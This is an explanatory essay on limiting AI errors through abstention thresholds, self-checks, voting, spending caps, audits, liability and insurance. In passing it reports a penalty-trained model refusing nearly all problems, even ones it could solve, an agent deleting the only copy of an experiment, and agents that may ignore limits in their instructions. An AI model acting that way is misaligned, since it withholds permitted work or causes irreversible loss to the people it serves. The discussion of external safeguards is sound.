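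### Declining to answer

When a system answers only above some confidence threshold, its coverage is the share of questions it answers. If its confident answers are right more often than its doubtful ones, raising the threshold reduces errors among the answers it gives but also lowers coverage.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) measured this trade-off in 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model answered 500 short factual questions and then rated its own answers. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the ratings into realistic probabilities, and a separate program released only the answers whose probability was above the threshold.

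| Threshold | Questions answered | Released answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

At the strictest threshold, the system answered one question in 25 and still got about one in nine of those wrong. A stronger model would decline fewer questions, because more of its answers are right to begin with.

Better confidence scores help too. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate selector on 8,000 of Qwen3-14B's trivia answers, labelled right or wrong, to predict which answers were right. Averaged over confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector released 31 answers per 100 new questions, of which about 4.5 were wrong. A filter that used Qwen3-14B's own confidence ratings released 20, with about as many errors. At the 85% threshold, the filter released only two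 answers to 2,000 questions, while the selector released answers to 21% of them.

The selector did much worse on questions that people had typed into Google. It released answers to fewer than one in ten, and 43% of those were wrong, so at those thresholds it would have scored better by never answering. A reviewer found that the automatic grading had marked some right answers as wrong, but correcting these still left the selector's score slightly below zero. Moon saw a similar failure after tuning a threshold on one set of questions and applying it to another. A law firm that chooses a threshold using landlord and tenant questions therefore shouldn't assume that it will work for immigration law.

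### Do models obey a stated threshold?

The models that Moon tested responded much more to the wording of their instructions than to the confidence threshold stated in them. This weakens the case for the simpler safeguard of letting the model decide when to abstain based on a stated threshold, as with the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. A stricter threshold should make models abstain more often, but raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. A developer who looked only at the 91% might think the models were following the threshold, but with the same line they abstained 93% of the time at the more lenient 50% threshold.

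Larger commercial models can also keep answering despite penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, that a wrong answer would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points. At 100 points, answering is better than abstaining only if the answer is at least 99% likely to be right. On a set of very hard exam questions, the models almost never abstained, however large the penalty.

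The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. Under penalties of ten points or more, this improved the average score of all ten models on the hard exam, but every score stayed below zero, which a model would get by never answering. The main problem was overconfidence. GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence averaged 91% and differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points.

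These results seem to conflict with the triage study, in which models that reasoned before answering followed the stated cost ratios closely. This may be because the triage models were choosing between two actions for a patient, whereas a model deciding whether to abstain has to estimate how likely its own answer is to be wrong. Moon found a similar gap in two 14-billion-parameter models. They responded to the threshold when the instructions gave the probability that an answer was right, but when they had to answer the questions themselves, the threshold hardly changed how often they declined. Moon also notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 75% and 90% they still did no better than if they had always abstained. For now, a hospital has better reason to trust a cut-off that it applies outside the model and tests on its own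 cases than one stated in the model's instructions.

Training a model with penalties can make it too cautious. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a very small model (1.5 billion parameters) that got about 70% of school maths problems right. After training with a penalty well below the break-even level, it abstained on only 1% to 3% of new problems. With a penalty four times the break-even level, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts. It had not learned to pick out the problems it was likely to get wrong.

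Models may already contain the information needed to decide better when to answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and found internal signals that separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small program that read some of these signals directly was right about whether to answer 12 percentage points more often, and it cut the share of answerable questions declined from 32% to 13%. But most commercial services don't give customers access to a model's internals. The study was also limited to detecting questions that have no answer, which is a different problem from detecting wrong answers to questions that do.

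### Asking a model to check instead of solve

A model can miss an error while it works on a problem and still find it when asked to look for it. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models 91 short descriptions of American taxpayers, along with the relevant law, and asked how much tax each person owed. They planted contradictions in some descriptions, such as Alice and Bob filing their 2017 taxes both jointly and separately. The models could decline to answer if the facts didn't determine the tax owed.

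Four of the models came within 10% of the correct figure on 89% to 97% of the ordinary cases. On the contradictory cases, they abstained at most 15% of the time and gave the same figure as without the contradiction 63% to 76% of the time. GPT-5 mini calculated that Alice owed $6,621 whether or not the description contradicted itself. Yet when the researchers asked the same four models only whether the facts were complete and consistent, they flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini identified the conflict between joint and separate filing.

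The researchers used this check as a gate that withheld the answer whenever the model reported a contradiction. For the four accurate models, the share of contradictory cases that still got the original answer fell to 11–15%. The gate needs one extra call to the model and lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by 0 to 5 points.

It has to ignore most of the model's other warnings, though. The models reported a missing fact in 80% of ordinary cases, often because the short descriptions left out details that a strict reader could demand. The four accurate models caught at least 95% of contradictions about filing status but only 30% to 59% of those about dependants. Some of the contradictions about dependants may not be real, since a taxpayer can have a child who doesn't legally count as a dependant.

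Contradictions are probably much rarer in real tax files than in this test, so a larger share of flags would be false. The model Kimi K2.5 caught 83% of the test's contradictions and wrongly flagged 4.4% of ordinary cases. At those rates, if one real file in 100 contained a contradiction, only about one in six flags would be right. Using the model could still be worthwhile if a clerk can settle each flag by asking the client a question.

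The check also can't find a mistake that the model is unable to recognise, because the same model writes the answer and checks it. A separate program can be better for narrow questions, such as whether a cited case exists. But the gate helped because it put a different question to the model. Repeating the original question worked much less well, with disagreements among three attempts exposing only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. Most of the models ran on settings that keep their answers nearly the same each time, so more varied attempts might have exposed more.

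### Voting on tiny steps

Repetition works much better when a model's mistakes are random slips. For the puzzle with more than a million moves, Meyerson and colleagues asked for one move at a time and kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If there are only two possible answers, each vote is right with probability p, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, then the right answer wins with probability

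pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is 99% accurate and voting continues until one answer leads by three, the chance of a wrong step is about one in 970,000. This takes just over three votes per step on average, because the first three usually agree.

An error rate of one in 970,000 gives only about a one-in-three chance of finishing a puzzle with 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to about 99% and takes roughly one more vote per step. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't need many more votes per step than short ones. The model in the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini, was more than 99% accurate per vote, and the researchers calculated that a lead of three would be enough.

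Voting makes things worse if the model is usually wrong. If a badly drafted clause misleads it 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes produces the right answer only 23% of the time, compared with 40% for a single vote. The puzzle was also easier than most work in one respect, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the models only had to carry it out, whereas much of the difficulty in a legal argument is choosing the strategy.

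### When the votes share a mistake

The formula assumes that votes are independent. Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time, and one in ten of its errors comes from a misunderstanding that recurs on every vote. Voting removes nearly all the random errors but none of the recurring ones, so about one step in 1,000 still goes wrong, however many votes are collected. That is about a thousand times the rate the formula predicts.

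Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of shared errors even in their puzzle. In a preliminary test of 10,000 steps, two runs of the model never failed on the same step, but by the rule of three, that result still allows shared failures on up to about 300 steps in a million. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. The researchers reduced these failures by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because the model had often become confused before producing them. A contract review might lack these warning signs, since a confident misreading can be short and well formatted.

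Using several different models may make the votes more independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps by comparing hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
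|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions they both got wrong. On the first set, when two models both got a question wrong, comparing their answers would have failed to expose the problem about 60% of the time. These figures don't measure how often two models get the same question wrong.

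Models also shared errors in a later test on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six of 46 graduate-level science questions wrong. The sample is tiny, and faulty questions may explain some of the shared errors. Adding weaker models can also make a vote less accurate than its best member, because several weak models that share a mistake can outvote a strong one that is right. The gap between models can be large. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models on questions that legal experts had reviewed, and accuracy on the multiple-choice ones ranged from 58% to 90.5%. The company with the acquisition contracts might therefore do better to use one good model.

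Shared mistakes also distort evaluations, because a model grading another's answers will mark a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, and this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader.

### Limits on what a system can do

All these methods are meant to lower the error rate, which is hard to measure once it is very low. Expected loss also depends on how much harm each error causes, and a firm can often control that without knowing how often errors occur.

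The simplest safeguard is a spending cap. Suppose an AI agent pays invoices, the bank blocks it from spending more than $10,000 a day, and an accountant reviews the payments every week. Between reviews the agent can lose at most $70,000, whether it makes one mistake a year or gets every payment wrong. The bank's software has to enforce the cap, because a faulty agent may not follow a limit written in its instructions. The cap limits only financial losses, and an agent can do serious harm without spending anything, for example by emailing a client's medical records to the wrong person. If 1,000 firms use the same agent with the same cap and it fails everywhere at once, they could lose $10 million a day between them.

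Making actions reversible also limits the harm. A backup, for example, would have limited the damage when the agent deleted the only copy of an experiment. For actions that can't be reversed, such as a large payment abroad, a delay gives people time to stop them. But a delay helps only if someone checks the action in that time or the error becomes obvious without a check. Waiting won't by itself reveal a misread clause, and some decisions can't wait, such as how to treat a patient who can't breathe. Some harm can't be undone, such as harm from a dose already given or an accusation that thousands of people have read.

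Random audits limit how long a fault can continue. If a firm audits a share a of its outputs and the auditor catches a share d of the errors in them, the average number of errors up to and including the first one caught is

1 / (a × d)

If a firm audits 5% of its outputs and catches every error in them, about 19 errors will get through, on average, before it catches one. This number doesn't depend on the error rate. If errors are rare, the audit takes longer to find one, and it may take years instead of days. Nineteen missed errors are tolerable if they are misspelt names, but not if they are wrong doses of a dangerous drug. The number is less predictable when errors are clustered.

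Organisations can also send the cases where an error would do the most harm to people. Suppose that 50 of the company's 1,000 contracts each put $50 million at risk, and the other 950 each put $1 million at risk. Having lawyers review the 50 would cost $60,000 and cut the money exposed to the AI system's errors by 72%. That percentage is the same whether the system misreads one contract in 100 or one in 100,000. But the review only reduces the risk if the lawyers are more accurate than the system. The organisation also needs to know which cases these are before anyone reviews them. This is possible when the price is in the contract, but a patient with a dangerous illness may arrive with ordinary symptoms.

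Dividing work into small steps makes it easier to limit what each model can do. Meyerson and colleagues argue that a model is easier to audit and confine when it sees and changes only one small part of a task. A law firm could let one model read a client's documents and another format the brief, and give neither access to the court's filing system. These limits would also make the system slower and less useful, so the firm has to weigh that loss against protection from errors it may never see.

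### Making firms pay for errors

A firm has less reason to accept such limits when someone else bears the loss. Liability can change this, as the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, but Air Canada's policy didn't allow that, and the airline refused to pay. It argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. A British Columbia tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

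The effect on a firm's decisions follows from the earlier rule about when a check is worth its cost. If the firm pays only a share s of the loss, the check is worth its cost to the firm when

p × d × s × L > c

The review of acquisition contracts is worth up to $4,000 to a firm that bears the whole loss from an error, but only $400 to a firm that bears a tenth of it, so the second firm won't pay a lawyer $1,200 to do it. Full liability makes a firm's incentive to pay for safeguards grow in proportion to the stakes. It also lets the firm choose the safeguard, and the firm usually knows more about its system than a regulator or a customer does.

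Firms often pay for only part of the loss their AI systems cause. If one in 20 misled customers sued an airline over a C$650 fare, the airline would pay for about 5% of the harm. Some victims never find out that an AI system made a mistake, and others can't prove that it caused their loss. A company with $20 million in assets can't fully pay for a $50 million error, even if a court orders it to.

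The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier to prove. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. A patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software could sue under it, but a tenant who lost her claim because of an invented precedent would need another legal basis, such as negligence.

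### Insurance

Insurance can pay victims when a firm can't. It can also encourage firms to adopt spending caps and regular audits before anything goes wrong, if insurers charge less to firms that have them. To set the price, though, an insurer needs some idea of how often the system fails. It also needs failures that don't all happen together. An insurer covering 1,000 hospitals can plan for one claim a year, but it can't easily plan for a 0.1% chance each year that all 1,000 hospitals claim on the same day.

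Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought permission from American regulators to offer policies that exclude liabilities linked to AI, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A firm with such an exclusion in its policy has a stronger reason to be careful, because it will pay for mistakes itself, but its victims may receive nothing if the loss bankrupts it.

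Exclusions are weak evidence that the systems are dangerous. An insurer may exclude a risk because it expects large losses, or because it doesn't have enough data to set a price. Armilla, a start-up, has arranged specialist cover through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The assessment gives the insurer a baseline, but this approach works best for errors common enough to measure.

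### Blame without control

Liability improves safety only if it falls on someone who could have prevented the error. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many accounts blamed on operator error even though a misleading indicator light suggested that a stuck valve had closed.

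A person who reviews an AI's output could easily be blamed for errors they had little chance of catching. Suppose a hospital buys an AI scribe, books more patients into the time it saves and requires doctors to approve every note. A doctor who has 30 seconds to read each one will eventually sign a false diagnosis. If the hospital can then blame her, it has little reason to buy a more accurate scribe or give her more time.

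The objection doesn't excuse every reviewer. Affable's lawyer chose his tools, ignored repeated warnings and could have looked up all 60 cases. The fatal 2018 Uber crash is a harder case. The safety driver was watching a video on her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors declined to charge the company. American crash investigators also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers and its safety procedures. The driver could have prevented the death by watching the road, but Uber had designed a job that required staying alert for hours while a machine drove.

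A court or employer could test how much control a reviewer had by asking whether she had the time, information and authority to reject the output, and whether other reviewers catch similar errors under the same conditions. If trained doctors miss half of the errors planted in an AI scribe's notes when they have 30 seconds per note, punishing a doctor who missed a real error will do little to protect the next patient. Making the hospital and the manufacturer share the cost of the harm gives the hospital a reason to schedule more time for review and the manufacturer a reason to improve the scribe.
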